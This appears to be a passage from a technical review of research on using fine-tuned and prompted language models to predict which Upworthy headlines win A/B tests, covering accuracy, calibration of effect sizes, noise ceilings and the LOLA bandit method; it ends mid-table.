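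These models could in principle have learned during training to recognise winners that Upworthy had published on its website. Jung and An repeated their memory check on two fine-tuned 8B models. Given the first half of each of 600 headlines, the share model completed none exactly and the count model completed one, and neither recalled winners more often than losers. Jung and An acknowledge that a fine-tuned model could still use vaguer memory. The 0.6B model's good score is some reassurance, since small models usually memorise less.

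### Less data, new formats and old tests

Jung and An retrained the share model on random parts of their training data. The embedding classifier, trained on the same fractions of its own data, is shown for comparison.

| Training data | Share model | Embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter (1,884 headline sets) | 77.8% | 73.6% |
| Half (3,768) | 84.5% | 74.4% |
| All (7,537) | 86.5% | 74.7% |

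The fine-tuned model needed more data than the classifier to reach its full accuracy, but it was already four points ahead with a quarter of the data. Each fine-tuned result comes from a single random draw.

Some of the drop in accuracy with a quarter of the data may come from shorter training. Jung and An kept the original setting of two passes through the data, so the model also received only about a quarter of the updates. A publisher with 2,000 past tests might do better than 77.8% by making more passes, but nobody has tested that here.

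They also checked how well a fine-tuned model copes with headline formats that it never saw in training. They ran this check on the CTR regression, which was the strongest model they had scored when they planned it. The changes in accuracy on headlines with the missing format were:

- question marks, no change (−2.2 to +2.2 points)
- quotations, up 1.2 points (−2.8 to +5.2)
- first-person words, down 1.5 points (−3.9 to +0.9)
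- digits, down 2.0 points (−4.4 to +0.3)

All four intervals include zero. The model can't simply have learned that question headlines lose, because it did equally well on them without having seen any in training. However, the intervals are wide enough to include losses of two to four points.

Training only on old tests lowered accuracy more clearly. The regression lost 4.1 points (1.6 to 6.5) on pairs from 2015 when its training data stopped in June 2013. That cutoff made the training data smaller as well as older. The embedding classifier had a similar loss, and more than half of it came from having less data. Jung and An didn't control for the amount of data with the fine-tuned model, so the effect of age alone is unclear. At most, changes in taste over a year and a half lowered accuracy by a few points.

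### LOLA's fine-tuned Llama

Ye and colleagues got a much weaker result from a similar model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict each headline's click-through rate and chose the headline with the highest prediction in each test. This method picked the observed winner in 46.86% of their 3,263 held-out tests, compared with 33.02% by their estimate of chance. Linear regression on OpenAI's embeddings picked the winner in 46.28%, a difference of 19 tests that could easily be luck.

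A linear regression on Llama's own embeddings scored 42.78%, so fine-tuning added about four points. This comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning better because both methods use the same model.

Their LoRA setup used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in each layer, which gave 1.7 million trainable weights, compared with 44 million in Jung and An's. They also minimized the squared error on the raw CTR, without adjusting for the story's appeal. They trained for ten passes through the data, with strong safeguards against overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data). They avoided the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama because they expected it to overfit more.

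Ye and colleagues report their best result in a footnote. They used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o to name the catchiest headline when given all the headlines in a test. It scored 48.82%, about two percentage points more than the fine-tuned Llama and 11 more than GPT-4 had scored when simply asked. They preferred Llama partly because of cost. Running the fine-tuned GPT-4o on the test set cost $71.77, or about two cents per story, while fine-tuning Llama cost about $3. Two cents per story is trivial for a publisher, but the researchers' concern about sending private data to OpenAI may matter more.

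### A fine-tuned model that lost to embeddings

Sirsat and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6B Qwen model that picked the winning headline in 35.70% of 3,263 tests, compared with 42.79% for a small neural network using embeddings. They don't report a chance level. If these are the tests Ye and colleagues used, as the matching number of tests suggests, chance is 33.02% and the fine-tuned model was less than three points above it.

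Sirsat and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small and that its earlier training on web text may have biased it toward sensational headlines. Size can't be the main reason, because Jung and An's 0.6B model was right on 83.2% of significant pairs. They don't report how often that model picked the winner of a test, but their CTR regression, which had almost the same pair accuracy, did so in 43.4% of tests, 18 points above chance.

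The training target is a more likely cause. Sirsat and colleagues put all of a test's headlines in one prompt and trained the model to generate the number of the winning option. Each test therefore supplied only one label, which did not distinguish a close runner-up from the worst headline. They trained their embedding model on the measured CTR of every headline.

But the training target can't be the whole explanation either, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o in Ye and colleagues' study also learned only to name the winner, and it did better than any other model they tested. Jung and An's model scored only about two points lower when trained on wins alone.

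Several details of the setup could account for the rest:

- Sirsat and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options. Jung and An drew a new order each time and averaged over every position, which matters because the untrained 8B Qwen often changed its answer with the order.
- Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was nearly seven times the one Jung and An chose and twice the highest they tried.
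- They applied LoRA to only two kinds of matrix, as Ye and colleagues did, and they report that the final validation loss, a measure of error on data not used for training, was higher than optimal.

They also report that the model named a nonexistent option in about 2% of tests, but fixing those answers would probably raise accuracy by less than a percentage point. The result is a reason for caution about this particular fine-tuning method, but only weak evidence against fine-tuning small models in general.

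### How 47% and 87% fit together

Ye and colleagues conclude that no language model they tried can predict the best headline "with high accuracy", while Jung and An report 87% accuracy. Jung and An's CTR regression helps explain the disagreement, because they modelled it on Ye and colleagues' method and scored it both ways.

| Model | Pair accuracy (chance 50%) | Top-1 hit rate | Top-1 chance | Share of the gap from chance to 100% |
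|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 82–84% for trained models (July 2024 draft) | 46.86% | 33.02% | 21% |
| Jung and An, CTR regression | 82.7% | 43.4% | 25.1% | 24% |
| Jung and An, click counts | 87.4% | 47.0% | 25.1% | 29% |

The last column divides a model's lead over chance by the largest possible lead. On that scale, the two CTR models are close, and they also have similar pair accuracies, so most of the disagreement comes from the metric. Jung and An's better training targets add only about five points on pairs and four on whole tests.

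The low hit rates come only partly from tests in which all the headlines did about equally well. In a third of Jung and An's test experiments, no two headlines differed significantly. If the count model did no better than chance in those, it picked the winner in about 58% of the others, and if it did better than chance, that figure is lower. Some of its misses in the others probably came from tests in which the top two headlines were close and noise in the clicks decided the winner.

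The 2025 abstract's description of the trained models as only "marginally" better than random seems too harsh, because Llama beat chance by nearly 14 points, or about 17 standard errors. But Ye and colleagues were asking whether a model could replace a headline test, and a model that misses the observed winner more than half the time can't do that reliably.

The LOLA paper's own simulations suggest a better use for the fine-tuned model. LOLA starts a live test with the model's predictions, then shows the headlines that do well to more readers. It counts each prediction as a set number of earlier impressions. About 1,000 worked best, roughly a third of what Upworthy typically gave a headline.

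When there was little traffic to test with, LOLA got 8% to 9% more clicks than running a standard test and then showing the winner. Using the model's choice without any test did about as well as LOLA. With more traffic, LOLA got 4% to 5% more clicks than either alternative. These results come from a simulation that replayed the archive and treated each headline's measured click-through rate as its true one, so a live test could turn out differently.

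## Can models say by how much a headline wins?

LOLA starts from the predicted click rates, not just their order, so an error in the size of a predicted gap can lead it to show readers the wrong headlines. Pair accuracy and the top-1 hit rate don't measure such errors.

Suppose headline A gets a click-through rate of 1.5% and headline B gets 1.0%. The effect size is 0.5 percentage points, or a relative lift of 50%. One model predicts 1.02% for A and 1.00% for B, and another predicts 6% and 1%. A third predicts 0.75% and 0.50%, which gets the relative lift right but only half the gap in percentage points. All three models pick the right winner, so each would score 100% for accuracy on pairs like this one.

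The size of the gap between two headlines matters to a publisher planning a test, because the number of readers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If a model predicts half the true gap, the publisher will plan for four times as many readers as it needs.

### Question headlines at Upworthy

Three Spotify researchers, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), ran the most direct test of whether models can predict the size of a headline's win in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They removed the faulty months from Upworthy's archive and took the two headlines with the most impressions from each remaining test, which gave 3,603 pairs. In 417 pairs, only one headline was a question. The question headline had a CTR 0.116 percentage points lower on average, a difference of about 9% of the archive's average CTR.

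They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's CTR separately, for a typical Facebook user of the time. It answered in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and they averaged ten answers per headline.

| Source of the estimate | Average gap, percentage points | Standard error | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' clicks | −0.116 | 0.024 | 100% |
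| GPT-4o-mini, raw | −0.045 | 0.012 | 39% |
| Calibrated, linear regression | −0.056 | 0.013 | 48% |
| Calibrated, boosted trees | −0.072 | 0.024 | 62% |
| Calibrated, random forest | −0.079 | 0.022 | 68% |

The raw predictions have the right sign but are far too small, so a publisher that used them to set the size of a test would include more than six times as many readers as it needed.

The raw shortfall arises because GPT-4o-mini's typical predictions for question headlines and other headlines are closer together than the click rates are. Persson and colleagues attribute it to random variation in the model's answers, but that can't be the reason. If the answers for a headline scatter around 80 basis points, their expected average is 80 whether the model answers once or ten times.

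### How calibration works

Calibration uses past human results to translate a model's predictions into realistic click rates:

1. Ask the model to predict the CTR of every headline in a set of past tests.
2. Fit a curve that gives the average measured CTR for each level of prediction, allowing for other known facts about the headline and the test.
3. Ask the model about the headlines in a new test and read their calibrated CTRs off the curve.
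4. Subtract one calibrated CTR from the other.

Suppose past headlines with a predicted CTR of 0.80% actually averaged 1.00%, and those with a predicted CTR of 0.90% averaged 1.25%. Calibration would then widen a predicted gap of 0.10 percentage points to 0.25 percentage points.

Linear regression fits a straight line, while random forests and boosted trees can fit a curve because they combine many simple decision rules. Persson and colleagues divided the tests into five groups and calibrated each group with a model fitted to the other four, so they never calibrated a test with a model fitted to that same test.

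About a third of the effect is still missing with the two flexible methods, so the abstract by Persson and colleagues goes too far in claiming that these methods close the gap between the model and readers. The remaining difference for the random forest is 0.037 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to +0.10. That range is compatible with perfect calibration, but also with a method that misses most of the effect. Persson and colleagues also don't test whether the flexible methods are better than the linear one.

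Some of the improvement may come from the calibration's other inputs rather than from GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Those inputs were the headline's length, the week of the test and the number of headlines in it. The week and the number are the same for both headlines in a pair, but the length can differ, and longer headlines tended to get more clicks at Upworthy. Persson and colleagues do not report fitting the same curve without GPT-4o-mini's predictions, which would show how much the predictions contribute.

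### What calibration assumes

Calibration needs two assumptions. **Surrogacy** means that the prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects clicks. For the average effect, it is enough that

E[CTR | prediction, other facts, question or not] = E[CTR | prediction, other facts]

where E is the average. Question headlines and other headlines with the same prediction, length, week and number of rivals must then get the same CTR on average.

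The surrogacy assumption would fail for a model that ignored question marks. The model would make the same prediction for "Batman has PTSD" with or without a question mark, so any curve based on that prediction would give both versions the same CTR. Calibration can only rescale differences that are already in the predictions. Since prompted models tend to underrate the question-mark penalty when they pick winners, surrogacy may well fail here.

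**Comparability** means that the relation between predictions and clicks is the same in the new test as in past ones. It could fail if readers' tastes changed or the provider updated the model.

Random variation in the model's answers also matters at this stage. In a linear calibration, the estimated effect shrinks to a fraction R of the true one:

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

V is the variance of the model's average predictions after accounting for the other inputs, σ² is the variance of its answers to the same prompt, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, using one answer per headline recovers 50% of the effect, and averaging ten recovers 91%.

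Historical tests can reveal a bad calibration, but they can't prove that a good one will work on new headlines. Persson and colleagues fitted the calibration curve to 333 earlier question tests and compared its predictions with the clicks in 84 later ones. The linear version was off by 0.20 points on average, or 3.8 standard errors. The flexible versions were off by 0.07 to 0.08 points, within the margin of error.

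That is still 60% to 70% of the whole question effect. An error shared by both headlines cancels out when one CTR is subtracted from the other, so it need not affect the estimated gap. For the same reason, passing the check doesn't show that the gap is right. Persson and colleagues also calculated a worst-case bound of 3.30 for the error caused by differences between the earlier and later tests, although two click rates can't differ by more than 1.

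### What calibration costs in human data

The 3,603 pairs represent roughly 23 million impressions, at a median of 3,178 per headline. A publisher without an archive of similar tests would have to collect this data first. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a blog post about the study, acknowledges that calibration requires the data that simulated tests are supposed to make unnecessary. It recommends using predictions to discard weak ideas before a test or to make a human test more precise, but not to replace one.

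For a new kind of treatment, Persson and colleagues suggest a small human pilot whose size minimizes

pilot readers × cost per reader + N × ℓ × P(the estimate is wrong by more than κ)

where N is the number of people who will get the new version, ℓ is the loss per person from a wrong decision, and κ is the smallest error that matters. A larger pilot costs more but makes a wrong decision less likely.

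This trade-off is unattractive for a single headline. A test needs about 155,000 impressions per headline, roughly fifty times Upworthy's median, to detect a gap of 0.116 points with 80% power. A much smaller pilot would reveal little about a gap of that size.

### Models that predict effects that are too large

In other studies, models predicted effects that were too large. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on whether a language model could rewrite liberal news headlines so that conservatives would trust them more. Replacing emotive words with milder ones had no effect on any outcome. A more substantial reframing raised conservatives' ratings of trustworthiness and completeness, but the models overestimated how well their rewrites would work.

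Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer found a similar problem in social science survey experiments. In their 2024 preprint, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones but tended to be too large. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions exactly twice the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

A 2026 review by Thomas Graeber and Christopher Roth covers more than 100 studies that used AI to simulate people. As Jung and An summarize it, the simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

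### Why the errors might run in opposite directions

Upworthy measured clicks, while the other studies recorded what people said. If models reproduce what people say, and wording changes opinions more than behaviour, models should overstate effects on clicks and do better on surveys. The results were the opposite, so this difference is not enough to explain them.

The response scale might matter more. On a short rating scale, a one-step difference can already be a large effect. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini used 80 basis points as its example answer, which may have kept the model's predictions close to that number. Changing the example would be an easy way to test this.

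Whether a model overestimates or underestimates an effect also depends on the effect's true size. Feroz and Kunst's milder wording had no detectable effect, so a model that predicted any clear improvement would have overstated it. A model can much more easily underestimate an effect that is clearly different from zero, such as the question penalty.

Models may also favour some styles of writing, including their own. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows how such a preference distorts a measured effect. In his model of an AI judge that passes or fails a system's outputs,

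reported effect = scale × true effect + bias

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones, so the scale is 0.85. If a change raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, the judge should report a gain of 1.7 points. But if the judge is three points less likely to recognise good outputs in the new style, it reports a loss of 0.25 points, and if it is three points more likely, it reports a gain of 3.65 points.

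The same mechanism could produce both kinds of error with headlines. A model that rates questions higher than readers do would underestimate how much a question hurts a headline, and a model that rates its own writing too highly would overestimate how much its rewrites help. This explanation fits both studies' results, but neither study isolates it as the cause.

The 39% describes an average over 417 tests, so errors on single tests can cancel out. Suppose question headlines do 0.10 points worse in each of four tests, and a model predicts gaps of −0.40, −0.30, +0.20 and +0.34. Each predicted gap is at least twice the true size, but the average prediction is −0.04, or 40% of the true effect.

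The standard errors suggest that the measured gaps at Upworthy had a standard deviation of about 0.49 points. Sampling noise had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, and subtracting its variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.4. If the true gaps followed a bell curve centered on −0.116, the question headline would be worse in only about 62% of tests.

The predicted gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so GPT-4o-mini did predict sizeable gaps for individual tests. Persson and colleagues don't report how closely these matched the measured gaps. Correcting the average would help in studying question headlines in general, but an editor needs to know the gap between two particular headlines.

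### Judged clarity and clicks in 183 tests

In a separate analysis, Schultzberg, who also co-wrote the Spotify study, compared individual effects using two headlines from each of 183 Upworthy tests with enough impressions. He had GPT-4o-mini rate the headlines rather than predict their clicks. The model scored each one five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly the headline told readers what they would get without holding back the point.

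He then asked how much of the variation in click differences the clarity differences could explain:

R² = covariance² / (variance of clarity effects × variance of click effects)

Noise in either measurement inflates its variance and makes R² too small, so he subtracted the estimated noise from the variances before calculating R². The corrected R² was 0.023, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. Without the correction, R² would have been about 68% as large, so noise is not the main reason for the weak result.

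Schultzberg also built a rule that would let a publisher adopt a new headline without a test if the chance of it being no better was at most 10%. To meet that limit, clarity had to improve by 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so all 183 headlines still needed a live test.

The result is weak evidence about models that predict clicks, because a clear headline can still be dull. But the method is the right one for judging the size of predicted gaps test by test. Using it on GPT-4o-mini's click predictions would show whether the tests with large predicted gaps also had large measured gaps.

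### Effect sizes from fine-tuned models

Jung and An use log-likelihood gain to measure how well fine-tuned models predict relative effect sizes. They calculate click rates with the formula from the click-count target, but replace α + s with α + βs, where α is the story's appeal, s is the headline's score, and β is a scale factor fit once on the training data. The gain is the log-likelihood of the clicks under these rates minus their log-likelihood under a single rate shared by all the headlines in the test. They report it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, per 1,000 impressions.

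The fracking test shows how the measure treats the size of the gaps between headlines. The four sets of scores below all rank the three headlines in the same order, and β is fixed at 1.

| Scores | Predicted clicks (actual: 15, 19, 34) | Gain for the whole test, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.35 | 19, 21, 28 | 2.7 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.7 | 16, 19, 33 | 3.9 |
| 0, 0.4, 1.4 | 10, 15, 43 | 1.6 |
| 0, 0.6, 2.1 | 6, 11, 51 | −6.2 |

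If a model ranks headlines perfectly but predicts gaps between them that are three times too large, its forecast is worse than one that predicts no differences at all.

| Method | Pair accuracy (chance 50%) | Log-likelihood gain, nats per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 69.4% | 0.015 (0.008–0.022) |
| Embedding classifier | 74.7% | 0.059 (0.052–0.065) |
| Pair classification, fine-tuned | 85.5% | 0.092 (0.083–0.101) |
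| CTR regression, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 0.096 (0.089–0.104) |
| Share matching, fine-tuned | 86.5% | 0.122 (0.112–0.131) |
| Click counts, fine-tuned | 87.4% | 0.130 (0.121–0.139) |

The pair classifier picked winners more accurately than CTR regression but had no advantage in log-likelihood gain, probably because its training labels showed which headline won but not by how much. The two methods trained on shares or counts did best on both measures.

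For most methods, β corrects any general tendency to predict gaps that are too large or too small. The click-count model had the highest gain in Jung and An's main results without this correction, so its predicted lifts seem to be about the right size already. The measure doesn't assess how well a method predicts the overall level of clicks, because α comes from the test's actual total.

The gains can be converted into a rough spread of predicted effects. If the predictions have the right scale and the lifts are modest,

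gain per impression ≈ ½ × CTR × (spread of relative lifts)²

The average click-through rate is 1.35%, so the fine-tuned click-count model's gain corresponds to a spread of about 14% between headlines for the same story, compared with about 9% for the embedding classifier and 5% for word counts. The fine-tuned model can therefore identify lifts large enough to interest a publisher, but its estimate for any one headline may still be imprecise.

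Jung and An didn't calculate the log-likelihood gain for the commercial prompted models, which only chose between two headlines and didn't estimate the size of the difference. Persson and colleagues collected numerical predictions from GPT-4o-mini, so the gain could be calculated from those without prompting the model again.

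## How much of the remaining error is noise

Jung and An's click-count model picks the observed winner in 47% of tests. But a worse headline sometimes wins by luck, which no predictor can foresee. Published counts allow a rough estimate that luck explains more than half of the misses on whole tests, but only a small part of the errors on significant pairs. The estimates of noise and the noise ceiling below are calculations from those counts, not published results.

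### The noise in a typical test

The average Upworthy headline drew 48 clicks from about 3,590 impressions, a click-through rate of 1.35%. If impressions are independent, the difference between two such headlines has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. That is a fifth of the average click-through rate, so the worse headline often wins a test of this size when the true gap is small. The better headline wins with probability Φ(true gap / standard error), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

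| True lift | Gap in percentage points | Better headline wins | Result is significant | Significant results that favor the weaker headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 60% | 6% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 69% | 8% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 84% | 17% | 1% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 98% | 51% | almost none |

Most publishers would welcome a 10% lift, but when the true lift is that small, the worse headline wins a typical Upworthy test almost a third of the time.

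The noise in a headline test depends more on the number of clicks than on the number of impressions. As a share of the click rate, the standard error of the difference between two headlines is roughly √(2 / clicks per headline), so halving it takes four times the traffic. The error is about 20% with 48 clicks per headline and about 30% in the fracking test, which averaged only 23.

A headline with 48 clicks has a 95% confidence interval for its click rate of about 0.97% to 1.73%, which is wide compared with the gaps between headlines for the same story. Ye and colleagues describe the intervals in these tests as relatively narrow. They are narrow compared with the spread over all headlines, which has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, judging by the settings they derived from their training data, but much of that spread is between stories.

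### The best possible score

The noise ceiling is the score of a predictor that knows every headline's true click rate. It depends on r, the correlation between true and observed differences over many pairs:

r² = variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + variance of noise)

If both kinds of difference follow bell curves centered on zero, the ceiling on pair accuracy follows in four steps:

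1. Rescale the true difference T and the observed difference so that each has a standard deviation of 1. The observed difference is then r × T + √(1 − r²) × E, where E is noise that has nothing to do with T.
2. Plot each pair of headlines as a point with coordinates T and E. The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the center is equally common.
3. The true winner changes along one straight line through the center, and the observed winner changes along another. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r).
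4. The true and observed winners disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which contain a share arccos(r)/π of the points.

The ceiling over all pairs is therefore

1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

When the true differences between headlines vary as much as the noise, r² is 0.5 and the accuracy ceiling is 75%. Even a predictor that always picked the better headline would be marked wrong on a quarter of the pairs, because noise would make the other headline appear to win.

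The ceiling is higher for pairs with a large observed difference. Suppose the observed difference is z standard errors. Part of it is probably luck, so the best estimate of the true difference is only r² × z standard errors, with an uncertainty of r standard errors either way. The observed winner is truly better with probability

Φ(r² × z / r) = Φ(r × z)

A perfect predictor is right on that pair just as often. With r² = 0.5, it is right on about 92% of pairs that only just reach significance (z = 1.96).

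### Estimating r from the archive

The share of significant pairs gives a quick estimate of the noise. If Upworthy's headlines had all been equally good within each test, about 5% of pairs would have differed significantly. Ye and colleagues counted 28%. A bell curve with 28% of its area beyond ±1.96 has a standard deviation of 1.81, or a variance of 3.27. Noise contributes 1 to that variance, because z is measured in standard errors, and true differences contribute the other 2.27. True differences therefore make up about 69% of the variance (r² ≈ 0.69), which puts the ceiling on accuracy over all pairs at about 81%.

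Two other figures are roughly consistent with r² = 0.69. At that value, about 70% of tests with four headlines should contain at least one significant pair. Jung and An found a usable pair in 67% of their test experiments, although they also required the two headlines to share an image and a lead paragraph. The gaps between question headlines and their rivals had a standard deviation of about 0.49 points, and noise alone would produce one of about 0.3, so r² would be around 0.63.

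Repeated tests would be a better way to estimate r². If the same two headlines ran in two separate tests, the two observed gaps would share the true difference but not the noise, and their correlation over many such repeats would equal r². Upworthy reran some headlines under new test numbers because, according to Ye and colleagues, an editor might need an extra test to make an informed decision. Editors presumably repeated tests that had been too close to call, so using only these repeats would make r² look too low.

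Repeats would still be worth analyzing because they include noise that the standard-error formula leaves out. For example, one reader may have seen the same headline several times, and Jung and An note that they don't model this or other sources of extra variation. If the real noise variance were 50% larger than the formula gives, r² would fall to 0.54 and the ceiling over all pairs to about 76%.

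The same conversion applies to Hut and Masoero's estimate that two runs of a marketing test would agree 69% of the time. Under the bell-curve model, two runs agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r²)/π. An agreement rate of 69% therefore implies an r² of 0.56, and a perfect predictor would score about 77%.

### The ceiling and the best models

The formula for pairs has no equally simple counterpart for tests with four headlines, but a numerical approximation is enough for a comparison.

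| Scored on | Chance | Click-count model | Ceiling if r² = 0.5 | Ceiling if r² = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50% | not reported | 75% | 81% |
| Significant pairs | 50% | 87.4% | 96% | 98% |
| Whole tests | about 25% | 47.0% | 58% | 68% |

The ceilings for whole tests assume four headlines, the most common number at Upworthy.

On whole tests, noise accounts for most of the remaining error. The click-count model falls 53 points short of a perfect score, and a predictor that knew the true click rates would still fall about 32 points short. A better model could therefore gain about 21 points in principle. The click-count model covers about half of the distance from chance to that predictor's score, compared with 29% of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

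Noise accounts for little of the model's error on significant pairs, because the ceiling there is so high. Of the model's 12.6 points of error, about two come from pairs in which the clicks favored the weaker headline. If r² were 0.5, about four would. Jung and An's pairs are more clearly separated than the average significant pair, so the true ceiling on their test set should be slightly higher. Even if the noise variance were 50% larger, a perfect predictor would score about 94% on significant pairs.

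Ye and colleagues' embedding model stayed near 40% accuracy on most splits, even on its own training data. A ceiling of about 68% suggests that the problem was its inputs, or a linear model too simple to use them fully, rather than noise.

A model given only the headlines is unlikely to reach the ceiling. The true click rate in a test is the rate among Upworthy's readers that week. That rate, and therefore which headline wins, may depend on things the wording doesn't reveal, such as what else was in the news or which jokes people had already seen.

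### Accuracy by size of gap

Accuracy rises with the gap in click rates, but this doesn't necessarily mean that noise causes most of the errors. The table gives Jung and An's results for each third of their significant pairs, with Opus judging each pair once.

| Gap in click rate | Fine-tuned 0.6B model | Opus 5.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest third | 79.8% | 67.3% | 12.4 points (8.9 to 16.0) |
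| Middle third | 82.8% | 71.5% | 11.3 points (7.9 to 14.7) |
| Widest third | 87.1% | 77.5% | 9.6 points (6.5 to 12.8) |

Noise can't be the main reason for these differences, because every pair in the table is significant. A perfect predictor would score about 95% at the threshold of significance and over 99% at three standard errors, so it would gain only a few points between the narrowest and widest thirds. The widest third is the best evidence that the errors come from the models themselves. There is little doubt about which headline won in most of those pairs, yet the small model is wrong on 13% of the pairs in that third and Opus on more than 22%.

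An imperfect predictor does better on wide gaps for a simpler reason, which is that a large true difference can survive a large error in the prediction. If its scores have a correlation of c with the observed differences, its accuracy on a pair with an observed difference of z standard errors is

Φ( z × √(1 − r²) × c / √(1 − c²) )

For c = 0.5 and r² = 0.69, this gives an accuracy of 73% at z = 1.96, 83% at z = 3 and 90% at z = 4. The corresponding ceilings are 95%, 99.4% and almost 100%. Accuracy rises by 17 points over this range even though there is little noise left to remove.

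The thirds don't correspond exactly to ranges of z, because Jung and An sorted the pairs by the raw gap in click rate. A gap of 0.8 points is stronger evidence when the story's click rate is around 1% than when it is around 3%. The winners of some pairs in the widest third may therefore be less certain than they appear, but all of those pairs passed the significance test.

A predictor with very little skill is hardly more accurate when a test has a clear winner. Maiorano measured how clearly the observed winner beat the runner-up in 1,678 Upworthy tests and compared this with whether his persona panel had picked the winner. The correlation was 0.059 (0.011 to 0.107), so unclear winners can't be the main reason for the panel's weak results.

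### Choosing the most separated pair

The bell-curve model is a simplification, and pair selection is one reason to be careful with it. Jung and An scored only the clearest pair from each test. If four headlines are equally good, at least one of their six pairs will still look significant about 20% of the time.

The formula Φ(r × z) already discounts large observed gaps, so it still holds when we pick the largest gap in a test, as long as r is right for that test. But r may vary between tests. In some tests, the editors may have written four headlines that readers liked equally, so any significant difference between two of them would be due to chance. If a tenth of all tests were like this, they would supply about 3% of Jung and An's pairs. A perfect predictor would pick the headline with more clicks in only half of those pairs, which would lower the ceiling by about 1.5 points.

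That is still far too little to explain the models' errors. The ceiling would fall to 87% only if a very large share of the tests were of this kind, and the archive would then contain fewer significant pairs than it does.

### Tests that editors stopped early

Upworthy's editors sometimes stopped tests because of the results so far, as Maiorano notes, and this affects the estimate of r. If an editor checks two equally good headlines five times at regular intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the editor will wrongly conclude that one is better about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

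If this happened often, some of the 28% of pairs that count as significant do so only because an editor stopped the test at a lucky moment, and r² is lower than 0.69. As a rough correction, removing a quarter of the significant pairs would reduce r² from 0.69 to 0.59 and the ceiling over all pairs from 81% to 78%.

The archive's traffic figures suggest that early stopping was not extreme. The middle half of the headlines received between 2,745 and 4,089 impressions each. If editors had stopped tests whenever they liked the result, the range would probably be much wider, although the figures can't rule out some early stopping.

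The months of faulty randomization could have inflated the share of significant pairs too. Maiorano found that 19% of the 1,695 tests he started with came from those months, compared with 22% of the 190 with a clear winner. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't suggest that the fault created many false winners among the clearest ones.

### Why winners look better than they are

Noise also exaggerates the size of significant wins. A gap has to be about 40% of the average click rate to be significant, so a headline with a small true advantage needs luck to count as a significant winner. When a true 10% lift reaches significance in the right direction, the measured lift averages nearly 50%. That average is also about 50% for a true 20% lift, so the measured size of a significant win does little to distinguish the two.

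Noise also inflates the apparent advantage of a test's winning headline. With r² = 0.69 and four headlines, the observed winner's click rate is on average 27% above the test's mean, but its true rate is only about 18% above. Nearly a third of the apparent advantage would disappear if the publisher showed the headline to new readers.

A model that predicts smaller lifts than the test measured may therefore be right. Before comparing predicted lifts with those of past winners, a publisher should shrink the measured lifts, for example by multiplying each by r². Scoring all headlines instead of only the winners also avoids most of the problem, because good and bad luck then balance out.

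### Predictions as imaginary impressions

Since a test is itself a noisy measurement, a prediction can be compared with a small test. Under the bell-curve model, a test with n impressions per headline has

r² = n / (n + 1,580)

because noise and true differences are equally large at about 1,580 impressions. Working back from the hit rates, the click-count model's predictions have a correlation of about 0.6 with the true differences, which is what a test with roughly 1,000 impressions per headline would achieve. For Jung and An's CTR regression, the model closest to Ye and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, the figure is roughly 600.

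LOLA treats the model's prediction as if it were earlier test data. If the model predicts a click rate of 1.2% for a headline and LOLA gives the prediction a weight of 1,000 impressions, that headline starts the test as though 1,000 people had already seen it and 12 had clicked.

The live part of LOLA is a bandit, an algorithm that changes how much traffic each headline gets while the test is running. The standard version, called the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm, gives every headline an optimistic score and shows the next reader the headline with the highest one:

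U₁ = c/n + α × √(log t / n)

Here c and n are the headline's clicks and impressions so far, t is the number of impressions for the whole test, and α controls how much the algorithm favors headlines it knows little about. LOLA calculates a second score that includes the imaginary impressions m and the predicted click rate p:

U₂ = (c + p × m) / (n + m) + α × √(log t / (n + m))

It takes the lower of each headline's two scores and shows the headline whose lower score is highest. At first, the second score is usually the lower one, so the predictions determine which headlines readers see.

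Taking the lower score protects the test against predictions that are far too high. Suppose the model predicts 2.0% for a headline that has received 3 clicks from 500 impressions, in a test that has reached 1,500 impressions. With α = 0.08 and m = 1,000, the settings Ye and colleagues chose, U₁ is 1.57% and U₂ is 2.09%. LOLA uses 1.57%, so the headline loses traffic sooner than it would if LOLA used U₂ alone.

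The protection made little difference in simulations. A version that used only U₂ got 0.74% more clicks than LOLA in the shortest simulations and 0.47% fewer in the longest.

Ye and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose the weight m from values between 600 and 1,400. They had centered this range on 1,000 after a trial on the test data, so a little information from the test data leaked into the choice. But the exact value hardly matters. A weight of 1,800 did almost as well, and ignoring the predictions altogether did worst.

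### What LOLA gained over testing and over the model alone

Ye and colleagues simulated stories with a total of 50 to 1,000 impressions per headline. They compared LOLA with the UCB bandit, the fine-tuned model's choice without any test, and a plain A/B test that split the first 20% of the traffic equally and gave the rest to the leading headline.

| Total impressions per headline | Of which in the A/B test | LOLA's gain in clicks over the A/B test | Over the bandit | Over the model alone |
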